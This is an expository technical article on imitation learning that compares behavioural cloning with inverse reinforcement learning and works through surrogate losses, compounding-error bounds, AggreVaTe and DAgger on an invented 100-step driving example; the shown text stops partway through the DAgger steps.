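# Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning: imitation when the cost function is unknown

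## Learning from demonstrations when the cost is unknown

Imitation learning methods train a machine-learning system to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert is often a person and sometimes another program. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives the usual reason for using these methods, which is that people can demonstrate many tasks, such as driving, that they find hard to program. The methods began in robotics but have spread well beyond it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous navigation and robot manipulation as uses, along with training a smaller language model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

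In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. An imitation learner isn't given the score it should do well on, only examples of an expert's behaviour. Two approaches dominate the field. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to choose the actions the expert chose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a score that would explain the expert's choices, then looks for behaviour that does well on that score.

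### The terms, on a 100-step road

In an invented example, a car has to drive along a road in 100 steps. Most steps are on open stretches, where the lane continues and the exact steering angle matters little. A few are at junctions, where the car must commit to one branch and a wrong command can put it off the road. It can also drift off the road elsewhere. Once off the road, it can return from a grass verge but not from a ditch.

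The *state* s is the situation at one step, here the car's position and heading and whether a junction is coming up. The *action* a is what the driver does there, such as steering left. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state, and π* is the expert's policy. A *cost function* C gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. Much of the literature instead uses a *reward function* r = −C. The *horizon* T is the number of steps, 100 on this road; some papers use H.

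Two more terms concern whole drives. The *state distribution* d_π is how often each state comes up when π is in control, averaged over the T steps. The *total cost* J(π) is the expected sum of costs over a drive. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the two fit together as

J(π) = T · E[C(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π(s),

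where E stands for the average. Total cost is the number of steps times the average cost of a step.

Suppose the true cost is 1 for each step off the road and 0 for each step on it. The expert never leaves the road, so J(π*) = 0. A learner stays on the road in nine drives out of ten, but in the tenth it goes into the ditch after step 60 and stays there for the remaining 40 of the 100 steps. Off-road states then make up 0.1 × 40/100 = 4% of its state distribution, so the average cost per step is 0.04 and J(π) = 100 × 0.04 = 4.

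The policy affects this calculation in two ways, because it picks the action in each state and its earlier actions determine which states come up. The ditch makes up 4% of the learner's state distribution and none of the expert's, so recordings of the expert don't show how to drive out of it. One early mistake can therefore lead to many later ones. The learner usually can't calculate d_π in advance either. Ross and colleagues point out that when the system's dynamics are unknown and complex, the only way to sample from d_π is to run the policy.

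### Why the cost is missing

The formula for J presupposes a cost function, which is often hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered an expert whose reward is unknown to the learner. They gave the example of a driver who wants to arrive soon, keep a safe distance and spare the passengers sudden braking, and observed that it may be difficult to specify exactly how to trade such aims off against one another. Similarly, a reader can often tell a good answer to a question from a poor one without being able to say how much completeness is worth giving up for brevity.

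Even a careful list of aims tends to leave things out. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a reinforcement learner is indifferent to anything its reward function omits, so the designer must also specify what the learner should not do, which is a much longer list. People forget these preferences because the world already satisfies them. An optimiser may also exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never wanted. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give this risk in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as one reason to prefer demonstrations.

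Engineers can sometimes write the cost function by hand, but only with a lot of work. Bagnell describes robots that cross rough country by planning the lowest-cost route over a map, which requires a cost for every patch of ground. In this kind of software, the function that turned terrain features into costs needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other piece of code. Engineers had to revise it again whenever they added a sensor or modified the planner. A cost function may therefore count as "unknown" partly because it is so laborious to specify, and a few hours of an expert's driving may provide the same information with less effort.

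In other tasks the meaning of the cost is clear enough, but nobody measures it. A driving log, for example, may record camera images and steering angles but not how the passengers felt. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that if the form of the reward function is unknown, a causal diagram of the task does not determine the expected reward of any policy. In its example, a driver's performance is an unknown polynomial function of the distance between cars. One could know exactly how steering and braking affect that distance and still be unable to say which of two policies is better.

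The cost may also exist only in the expert's judgement. Particle accelerator operators recognise a "good" beam, but according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), their idea of one is based on intuition gathered over decades. Everyday skills can be just as hard for people to explain. In the course slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks students, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Parr is more doubtful about finance, where costs and rewards refer to real quantities such as money. A firm that can measure its losses directly has less reason to infer them from a trader's behaviour.

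Imitation is also used when the cost is known but hard to optimise. Ross and colleagues trained one of their learners to play *Super Mario Bros.* from the choices of a near-optimal planner, which needs an explicit objective to plan. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give the usual motive for copying such a program: algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, whereas a neural network trained on their decisions responds in a short, fixed time. Researchers can score the copy with the original objective and improve it by reinforcement learning. When the cost is unknown they can do neither, which makes the problem harder.

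### The aim: a small gap under an unseen cost

The learner should keep the *imitation gap* small. This gap, J(π) − J(π*), is the amount by which the learner does worse than the expert under the true cost. On the 100-step road, it was 4. Viano and colleagues state the goal in a form common in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected return should be no more than ε below the expert's, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen beforehand.

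The learner never observes the cost, but if it behaves exactly like the expert, it incurs the same cost as the expert, whatever the cost function is. Ross and colleagues therefore look for a bound on J(π) that holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1 and depends only on how closely π mimics the expert. The learner can measure this closeness through a substitute, or *surrogate*, loss.

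The learner is measured against the expert, who need not be the best possible driver. Bagnell remarks that people are not optimal decision-makers by any reasonable definition, and that the world is more complicated than the models used to describe it. If the expert ends up in the ditch on one drive in fifty, a learner with a gap of zero may do so too. The gap could even be negative if the learner happened to drop one of the expert's bad habits, but nobody could confirm this without knowing the cost. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation learning does not generally aim to beat the expert, though some methods give less weight to demonstrations that appear unreliable.

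When the expert is flawed, behavioural cloning reproduces the flaw. Inverse reinforcement learning must treat the flaw as either a mistake or a preference, because it infers the cost from the expert's behaviour under an assumption about how good that behaviour is.

### Copying the actions: ALVINN

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as labelled examples, with each state as an input and the expert's action as its label. Any method of supervised learning, which fits a rule to labelled examples, can then produce a policy. The approach is usually traced to a road-following neural network from Carnegie Mellon University, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988. The network had 1,217 inputs, nearly all from a coarse video image and a laser range finder, one layer of 29 hidden units, and 45 outputs representing directions from sharp left to sharp right. After training, it steered a converted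 Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

The 1988 ALVINN network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Accounts often describe ALVINN as learning from a human driver, but only later versions did so, and in 1988 this was still a plan. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that ALVINN could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver, which is cloning in the present sense, and that it had reached speeds of up to 20 miles per hour.

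The first paper already described both difficulties of the 100-step road. Pomerleau warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre after a mistake. He also warned that at a fork the network might favour two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering would swing back and forth between them.

### Inferring the cost: Kalman, Russell, Ng

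Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Control engineers knew a version of the problem long before it had that name. Bagnell traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function. Bagnell therefore prefers the older term "inverse optimal control". Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998 in a short paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, partly because the rewards of people and animals cannot be observed.

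In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this task, which they defined as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested using it to learn a skill from someone who has it and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which has remained a problem for the approach ever since.

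Inferring a reward can help even when the goal is a policy, because the reward can apply in situations the expert never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly, using example routes from an expert. Cloning may teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. If the robot instead learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that aren't in the examples. This depends on the inferred preference being at least approximately right and on the robot having a map to plan with.

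*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the two methods by what they search. Behavioural cloning searches a *policy class*, the set of policies the learner can represent, for one that fits the data. Inverse reinforcement learning searches a *reward class* for a reward whose best policy imitates the expert, where "best" is defined in a way that allows for some randomness.

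### What the learner may use

Methods also differ in what they require besides demonstrations. With *recorded demonstrations only*, the learner has a fixed record of what the expert saw and did, and cannot interact further with the road or the driver. This is enough for cloning, which only matches actions to states and so does not need to work out where an action leads. However, the record must include the actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat learning from only the expert's successive states, as in a video, as a separate branch, in which the learner has to work out how to act from those states.

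Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses both demonstrations and rollouts. A rollout is a drive by the learner's own policy, on the real road or in a simulator, that shows where the policy ends up but gives no score. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most such algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and finding a policy that does well on it. The second step requires knowing the consequences of actions, and a reliable model of the road can provide this in place of rollouts. Adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until the states it visits and the actions it takes resemble the expert's, also requires interaction with the environment, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026).

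Inverse reinforcement learning tends to require live interaction with the environment, but not always. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list five papers on inverse reinforcement learning. The method in the 2016 paper trains through interaction, while the methods in the four papers from 2022 to 2024 train offline, from fixed data. These later methods avoid live trials, but whatever they assume about how the environment responds must still come from the data.

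An *interactive expert* will also say what to do in states that the learner has reached. DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, depends on this. The learner drives, the expert names the right action for each state it visits, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. In Bagnell's description, the teacher's steering angle goes into the data set but the car does not execute it, so the learner visits the states its own errors lead to. The data can then show how to leave the verge, but the expert must stay available and judge situations they might never have got into. Some variants reduce the expert's work by asking for help only when the learner's confidence falls below a threshold.

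Viano and colleagues distinguish these arrangements from two others that give the learner more information. In one, the learner can also observe the long-run value of an action, which is the total reward expected if the expert takes over afterwards. In the other, the learner queries the expert and also sees the rewards, so the cost is no longer hidden and the learner can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

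## How an imitation loss stands in for the unknown cost

With a known cost function and unlimited practice, a learner would search its policy class for the policy with the smallest total cost:

minimise J(π) = T · E[C(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π(s).

Behavioural cloning minimises the average disagreement with the expert over a set of recorded states, instead of the unknown cost. Four replacements turn the ideal problem into this one. Each avoids a part of the formula that is missing or too hard to compute, but also loses something from the original problem.

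### From total cost to training loss

The cost C goes first. In its place comes a loss ℓ(s, π) that measures how far the learner's choice in state s departs from the expert's. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. For a learner that chooses partly at random, ℓ(s, π) is the probability of a different action. The problem becomes

minimise E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π.

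An imitation loss ignores how much a mistake matters, but it gives the learner a known target. Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020) point out in *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* that the smallest value of such a loss is zero whatever the cost function is, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy. By contrast, nobody can say in advance what the smallest J is on a given road.

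The new problem remains hard, because the states depend on the policy. Ross and colleagues note that this makes the objective non-convex, so that an optimiser may get stuck in a poor solution, even when ℓ itself is convex in the policy. Cloning avoids the difficulty by taking the states from the expert:

minimise E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π*.

The states now come from the recordings, so they stay fixed while the policy changes. The recordings contain no evidence about states that only the learner would reach, such as the ditch. A policy with a low loss on the expert's states can therefore do badly over a whole drive. In the worst case, the gap between its performance and the expert's grows with the square of the drive's length.

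The next step is to replace the zero-one loss with one that a computer can minimise. Suppose a network computes a score f(s) from the camera image at a fork, and the car goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. A small change to the network's weights changes the score slightly, but the zero-one loss changes only when the score crosses zero. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it cannot improve the weights where the loss is flat. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes minimising the average zero-one loss on a sample as computationally intractable for many non-trivial classes of functions.

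The usual substitute losses have a slope. If y is the expert's choice at the fork, +1 for right and −1 for left, then the *margin* is m = y · f(s), which is positive when the learner agrees with the expert. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), so it reaches zero only when the margin is at least 1. The log loss is −ln π(a*|s), where π(a*|s) is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action a*. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common loss is the squared difference between the expert's action and the learner's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) shows that minimising this loss amounts to fitting a model in which the expert's actions have a Gaussian distribution centred on the learner's prediction.

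When log loss or squared error replaces the zero-one loss, training no longer directly minimises the rate of mistakes. The log loss still limits that rate, because −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. An average log loss of 0.02 therefore means that the learner departs from a consistent expert at most 2% of the time on the states used to compute that average. Squared error gives no such limit for steering angles, because two angles almost never match exactly and the zero-one loss would be close to 1 for nearly any learner. A small squared error keeps the cost low only if similar angles have similar costs, which is plausible on open road but less so at the edge of a ditch.

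Finally, nobody can compute an expectation over the expert's states, so the learner averages over the N recorded pairs:

minimise (1/N) · Σ ℓ(s_i, π).

An imitation loss computed from recordings misses whatever is too rare to appear in them. Ten drives on the 100-step road give 1,000 pairs, but the pairs within a drive depend on one another. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, therefore treat each time step as a separate learning problem, to which each drive contributes one independent example. By that count, ten drives give ten examples of step 60. If one drive in twenty meets an icy junction there, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten will. More recordings would lower that chance, but they would not help if the policy class lacks the expert's policy. Yan and colleagues call the loss that remains even for the best policy in the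 class *policy class bias*.

### Why disagreement limits any cost

Replacing C by ℓ may look reckless, since whoever chooses ℓ knows nothing about C. A short argument justifies it for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action a* in a given state s. The learner takes action a with probability π(a|s). Compared with the expert, its extra immediate cost in that state is

Σ_a π(a|s) · [C(s, a) − C(s, a*)].

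The term for a = a* is zero. In every other term the bracket is at most 1, because C lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at most the combined probability of all the other actions:

extra immediate cost in s ≤ P(a ≠ a*) = ℓ(s, π).

The argument uses only the range of C, so the bound holds for every cost function with values in that range, including the true one. It also holds after averaging over any distribution of states. If costs ran from 0 to 50, the right-hand side would be 50 times as large. No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about C, because the two sides are equal when the cost is 1 for every departure from the expert and 0 otherwise.

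The one-step bound leaves out how a wrong turn affects what happens afterwards. Ross and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole drive. They replace the 1 with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This gives a bound on J for any cost function in the range.

The bound becomes much less informative when the expert acts at random. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert who, in every state, picks one of two actions with equal probability. A learner that always picks the same one disagrees with the expert half the time, so its zero-one loss is 0.5. But both actions must be optimal because the expert is, so the learner is also optimal and its imitation gap is zero.

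Syed and Schapire prove that if the learner's error rate on the expert's states is ε, the imitation gap for an arbitrary expert is at most proportional to √ε, so halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. The square root comes from choosing a threshold c to balance two terms. A state is *settled* if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − c, and at most a fraction ε/c of the states can be unsettled. Disagreement in settled states adds a term proportional to c, and the unsettled states add one proportional to ε/c. The sum c + ε/c is smallest at c = √ε. For a near-optimal expert, Syed and Schapire obtain a bound proportional to ε, plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy, though this bound grows faster with the length of the task.

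### Two meanings of "surrogate"

Researchers use the word "surrogate" for two different substitutions. The hinge loss is a surrogate for the zero-one loss, which is known but hard to minimise. The zero-one loss is in turn a surrogate for a cost that nobody observes. A well-developed theory supports the first substitution, but the second has much less support.

Bartlett and colleagues worked out the theory for choices between two labels, such as left and right. Let R be the error rate of some rule and R* the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. Let R_φ and R_φ* be the same quantities measured with a substitute loss φ. They proved that

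ψ(R − R*) ≤ R_φ − R_φ*,

where ψ is a function that they calculate from φ. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. For the squared hinge loss it is θ², and for the exponential loss e^(−m) it is 1 − √(1 − θ²). A rule within 0.01 of the lowest possible hinge loss is therefore within 0.01 of the lowest possible error rate. The same 0.01 guarantees an error rate within 0.1 of the lowest for the squared hinge loss, and within about 0.14 for the exponential loss.

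The inequality is informative exactly when φ is *classification-calibrated*, meaning that wherever one label is more likely than the other, forcing the score to favour the less likely label raises the lowest achievable loss. Driving R_φ to its minimum then also drives the error rate to its minimum. A convex loss is classification-calibrated if it is differentiable at margin zero with a negative slope there, as the hinge and log losses are. Convexity alone isn't enough. Bartlett and colleagues construct a convex, steadily decreasing loss that isn't classification-calibrated because it has a kink at margin zero.

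This part of the theory assumes unlimited data and allows any policy, to isolate the effect of changing the loss. With a limited policy class, the policy with the lowest hinge loss may not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

No comparable theorem connects the zero-one loss to the unknown cost. Bartlett and colleagues could calculate ψ because both losses are known functions of the same score and label. The imitation learner has the expert's action but no record of what another action would have cost, so it must rely on the worst-case bound. Reducing the loss lowers this bound, but the cost may still rise. Only a loss of exactly zero ensures that the learner's cost equals the expert's under any cost function.

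Engineers can test a policy by holding back some recordings and counting how often its actions differ from the recorded ones. This shows whether minimising the hinge loss reduced the error rate. The recordings don't contain the cost, so they can't show whether a lower error rate improved the driving.

### The price of weighting every mistake equally

Suppose training produces two policies for the 100-step road. Policy A disagrees with the expert only on open road, where each disagreement adds 0.01 to that step's cost. Policy B disagrees only at junctions, where each disagreement adds 1.

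| Policy | States where it disagrees | Extra cost of each disagreement | Zero-one loss | Average extra one-step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, all on open road | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| B | 1%, all at junctions | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Policy B has fifty times the one-step cost of policy A but half the zero-one loss, so a learner that minimises that loss will choose B. Both policies satisfy the one-step bound, which equals B's cost but is a hundred times A's.

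Choosing B would be defensible for someone who knew nothing about the cost. A policy's zero-one loss is the largest average extra cost that any C between 0 and 1 could give it, so B has the better worst case. But people usually know something about the cost, such as that junctions matter more than straights, and the zero-one loss doesn't reflect this. The log, hinge and squared losses penalise large or confident errors more than small or hesitant ones, but they still penalise the same error equally on an empty straight and at a junction.

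Experiments with robot arms suggest that weighting all states equally in the imitation loss can considerably reduce a policy's success rate. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, first trained a cloned policy and froze it. They then trained an adversary, a second network that adds small disturbances to the policy's actions to make the task fail, and learned an estimate of how likely failure is after any given action. A recorded state gets a high *criticality* score if a small disturbance to the expert's action there makes failure much more likely. When they retrained the policy with more weight on critical states, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%.

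Success rose from 68% to 91% at stacking cubes and from 61% to 83% at hammering a nail, but stayed at about 25% at inserting a peg. On a real arm, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each real-arm figure comes from only 25 attempts, so successes at stacking cubes rose from 14 to 19, and chance could account for some of that increase.

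Ciftci and colleagues also found that in simulated cube stacking, the ordinary clone tended to make larger errors in more critical states. They attribute this to the many recorded states in which the robot is moving through free space, where errors matter less. These make up most of the data, so they dominate a loss that weights every state equally. Critical moments can also look uneventful, as when the gripper lines up over the hammer's handle before touching anything.

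Guessing the weights by hand is risky. When the team gave more weight to states where the gripper was close to the object, average success fell to 2%. Giving more weight to small movements resulted in 34%, also worse than equal weighting. The criticality scores did better, but calculating them required trial runs and a signal for success or failure. The method therefore used some information about the cost that a learner with only recordings lacks.

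### When disagreement is the cost

In some tasks equal weighting does no harm, because C and ℓ are the same function. Ross and colleagues give the case where the only aim is to predict the expert's actions. Someone building a traffic simulator, for example, might want model drivers that turn wherever real drivers turn, whether or not the turn is sensible. Any departure from the real driver's actions then has a cost of 1, wherever it happens, so policy B really is better than policy A.

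Under that cost, J(π*) is zero and J(π) is T times the learner's disagreement rate in the states it visits. If the surrogate loss ℓ is at least as large as C in every state, T times its average on the learner's own states is an upper limit on the total cost, even when ℓ and C differ. The loss on the expert's states can still give a misleading estimate of that cost.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost: AggreVaTe

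If costs can be observed during training, the learner can weight each mistake by its consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014) developed AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate") from the interactive algorithm DAgger to do this, in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. They show why it is needed with the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's action is always to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that only tries to agree with the expert may learn to drive off the cliff.

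AggreVaTe scores an action by the expert's *cost-to-go*, Q*(s, a), instead of by whether it matches the expert's action. The cost-to-go is the expected total cost from state s to the end of the task if the car takes action a now and the expert drives from then on. On the 100-step road, with a cost of 1 for each step off the road, a wrong turn that puts the car in the ditch for the last 40 steps has a cost-to-go of 40. A drift onto the verge that the expert corrects after two steps has a cost-to-go of 2, although the zero-one loss is 1 for both mistakes.

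To collect one example, the algorithm picks a time step at random and lets the current policy drive until then. It tries an action at that step, hands control to the expert for the rest of the drive, and records the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from that step on. It repeats this many times, adds the results to all the earlier data, and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. One way is to fit a model that predicts Q* for each action and then take the action with the lowest prediction. The new policy drives in the next round, so the examples come from states that the learner reaches.

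An identity known as the performance difference lemma explains why these are the right weights. Let V*(s) be the expected cost from s onwards if the expert takes over at once. Then

J(π) − J(π*) = T · E[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π(s).

Here Q* and V* count only the cost of the remaining steps. The difference Q* − V* is the cost that one departure from the expert adds to the total. Its average over the learner's states, times T, equals the imitation gap. Bounding the gap with the zero-one loss means replacing this difference with its largest possible value, u, wherever the learner disagrees with the expert.

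The weighted loss also handles an expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions. Both actions have the same cost-to-go, so the learner incurs no penalty for settling on one of them. Ross and Bagnell call their result a *regret* reduction because its guarantee depends on how much worse the learner's choices are than the best available ones, whereas DAgger's depends on how often the learner disagrees with the expert.

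AggreVaTe needs far more driving than DAgger, because a full drive on the 100-step road gives DAgger 100 labelled states but gives AggreVaTe only one estimate of cost-to-go. Ross and Bagnell suggest learning a reasonable policy by plain imitation first, then refining it with AggreVaTe. They also describe a case where the method fails because the expert is too good. The expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, which every policy in the learner's class would fall off. There is a longer, safer road, but the expert's cost-to-go is lower on the narrow one, so the learner takes the narrow road and eventually falls.

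The most serious limit for imitation learning is that somebody has to supply the costs. Ross and Bagnell let the expert state the cost-to-go directly, and they think even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for driving off a cliff, may improve the policy. But Viano and colleagues consider it unclear how to estimate these values directly when the learner observes no rewards.

Their own algorithm, OVI, instead uses a set of candidate value functions, which they assume includes the expert's true one. The learner asks the expert for actions along its own drives and looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the candidate least favourable to that policy. If the expert is deterministic, minimising the zero-one loss is equivalent to doing this with every possible function with values between 0 and 1 as a candidate. With a smaller set, the learner can ignore disagreements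 with the expert that lose little value under every candidate.

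## How one-step errors add up over a trajectory

Behavioural cloning keeps its loss low on the expert's states, but the learner visits different states when it acts on its own. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes the resulting *compounding error problem*, in which the learner's trajectory can end up much further from the expert's than the one-step errors would suggest, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon.

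### Where the two factors of T come from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for cloning worsens with the square of the horizon. If a policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε on the expert's states, then for any cost function with values between 0 and 1,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If the expert is deterministic, we can prove this by comparing two drives. Suppose the learner and the expert drive identical cars, start in the same place and meet the same chance events. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, both cars pass through the same states and incur the same costs.

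Let ε_t be the learner's disagreement rate on the states the expert visits at step t, so that the average of ε_t over the T steps is ε. If the learner's first wrong action comes at step t, all its earlier actions matched, so it is in a state that the expert reached too. The probability of a first wrong action at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that the cars may separate, and the learner can pay at most 1 more than the expert at each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain, counting step t itself. Adding up over all steps gives

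J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t (T − t + 1) · ε_t ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T · Tε.

The bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The proof assumes the worst possible cost at every step after the first mistake, because a low loss on the expert's states is no evidence of how the learner behaves in other states.

### The road in numbers

Suppose the learner on the 100-step road disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps, so ε = 0.001. The bound then allows an extra cost of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10, the same as spending a tenth of the drive off the road.

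The actual cost depends on what follows a mistake. Suppose the car has a 0.001 chance of taking a wrong action at every step, and any wrong action immediately takes it off the road, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step. If the car then stays off the road, the chance that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected extra cost of about 4.9. If the car returns to the road after one step, the expected extra cost is only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The first cost is nearly fifty times the second, even though the loss on the expert's states is the same in both cases.

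The bound is about twice the extra cost in the ditch example because it counts every mistake as affecting 100 steps, although a mistake at step 60 can affect only 41. Suppose instead that the only difficult junction is at the start, and that the learner goes wrong there with probability 0.1 and agrees with the expert everywhere else on the road. Its average disagreement rate is still 0.001, but its expected extra cost is now 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound.

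In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use the same construction to prove that the quadratic rate is tight. In their CLIFF problem, a single wrong action at the start leaves the learner in a bad state permanently. Ross and colleagues report that Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example has a total cost of (1 − εT) · J(π*) + T²ε. A learner incurs this cost if it matches the expert's cost with probability 1 − εT and otherwise incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

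Errors can also compound when nothing is permanent. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 4.7 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001, where independent errors would give 0.1. The same formula results if there are two possible symbols and a mistake makes every later symbol wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it.

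### The performance difference lemma

The quadratic bound uses the learner's error rate on the expert's states. Measuring the error rate on the learner's own states allows a better bound, which follows from the performance difference lemma, the identity behind AggreVaTe. Viano and colleagues trace the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. According to the lemma, the learner's extra cost is the sum, over the steps of its own drive, of what each of its actions would add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards.

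Ross and colleagues prove it by handing over the wheel one step later each time. Let the learner drive the first t steps and the expert the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's drive, and with t = T it is the learner's. Raising t by one changes a single decision, which the learner now makes in a state that it has reached itself. The expected total cost changes by the average of Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the cost added by letting the learner make that decision instead of the expert. The T changes add up to the whole gap:

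J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t E[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] = T · E[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)].

In the sum, s comes from the learner's states at step t, and in the last expression from d_π, the learner's states over the whole drive.

For a deterministic expert, the difference Q* − V* is zero when the learner picks the expert's action. Otherwise it is at most u, the recoverability constant. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate ε on its own states, then

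J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Swamy and colleagues also write the lemma the other way round, using the expert's states and the learner's cost-to-go:

J(π) − J(π*) = T · E[V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a*)], with s drawn from d_π*.

Here V^π and Q^π are the expected costs if the *learner* keeps driving. This version needs only recorded states, which is convenient for cloning, but the added cost of a mistake now depends on how well the learner recovers. Bounding that added cost by T gives T²ε again.

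Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the LOOP problem, taken from Ross and Bagnell. LOOP has a bad state that the expert could leave in one step but never enters, so the demonstrations don't include it. A cloned learner that gets there may therefore keep making the wrong choice until the task ends. Similarly, a car on the verge may stay there as long as a car in the ditch, because nobody showed the learner how to steer back.

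### When one mistake is cheap

On the 100-step road, if the expert can always return from the verge within two steps, u = 2. A disagreement rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states then limits the extra cost to at most 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. If a mistake at the first step can put the car in the ditch, u = 100 and the bound is 10, which is no better than the cloning bound.

Ross and colleagues give two conditions under which u is small. If the cost measures disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. More usefully, u stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would have been in without the mistake. If that takes k steps, a mistake can add at most k to the total cost, whatever the cost function is. An engineer who knows how the car handles can therefore sometimes bound u without knowing the cost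 function.

Recoverability depends on the cost as well as the expert's skill, as Swamy and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the cost is 1 at every step on which the car is behind schedule, and the car can't make up lost time. Two steps on the verge near the start then add almost as much to the total cost as going into the ditch, however well the expert steers back onto the road.

The zero-one loss is almost always 1 for steering angles, so the bound needs a different loss. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate recoverability so that a wrong action may add at most μ times its distance from the expert's action to the expert's cost-to-go. This holds if the cost-to-go never changes by more than μ per unit of steering, which rules out cases where one extra degree puts the car in the ditch.

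### Forward training

The bound uTε is useful only if the learner rarely disagrees with the expert in the states it reaches itself, and cloning doesn't train on those states. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proposed the *Forward* algorithm, which trains a separate policy for every time step. The first policy learns from the expert's action at step 1. That policy then acts for one step, and the second policy learns from the expert's action in the resulting state. The third learns from the expert's action at step 3, after the first two policies have each acted for one step, and so on to the end of the task.

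Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will encounter in use. If the policy for step 12 tends to drift towards the verge, the one for step 13 learns from the expert how to steer back. But the 100-step road needs 100 policies, and training can't stop early, because the remaining steps would have no policy. Ross and colleagues consider this impractical for most real applications, though OVI, the value-based algorithm of Viano and colleagues, also learns one time step at a time.

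Ross and Bagnell also proposed SMILe, which starts with the expert in full control and gradually replaces it with a random mixture of learned policies. This works for long tasks, but the learner may pick one of the worse policies in the mixture at any step.

### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy for the whole task. It starts by cloning the expert's own drives, then repeats four steps:

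1. Roll out the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
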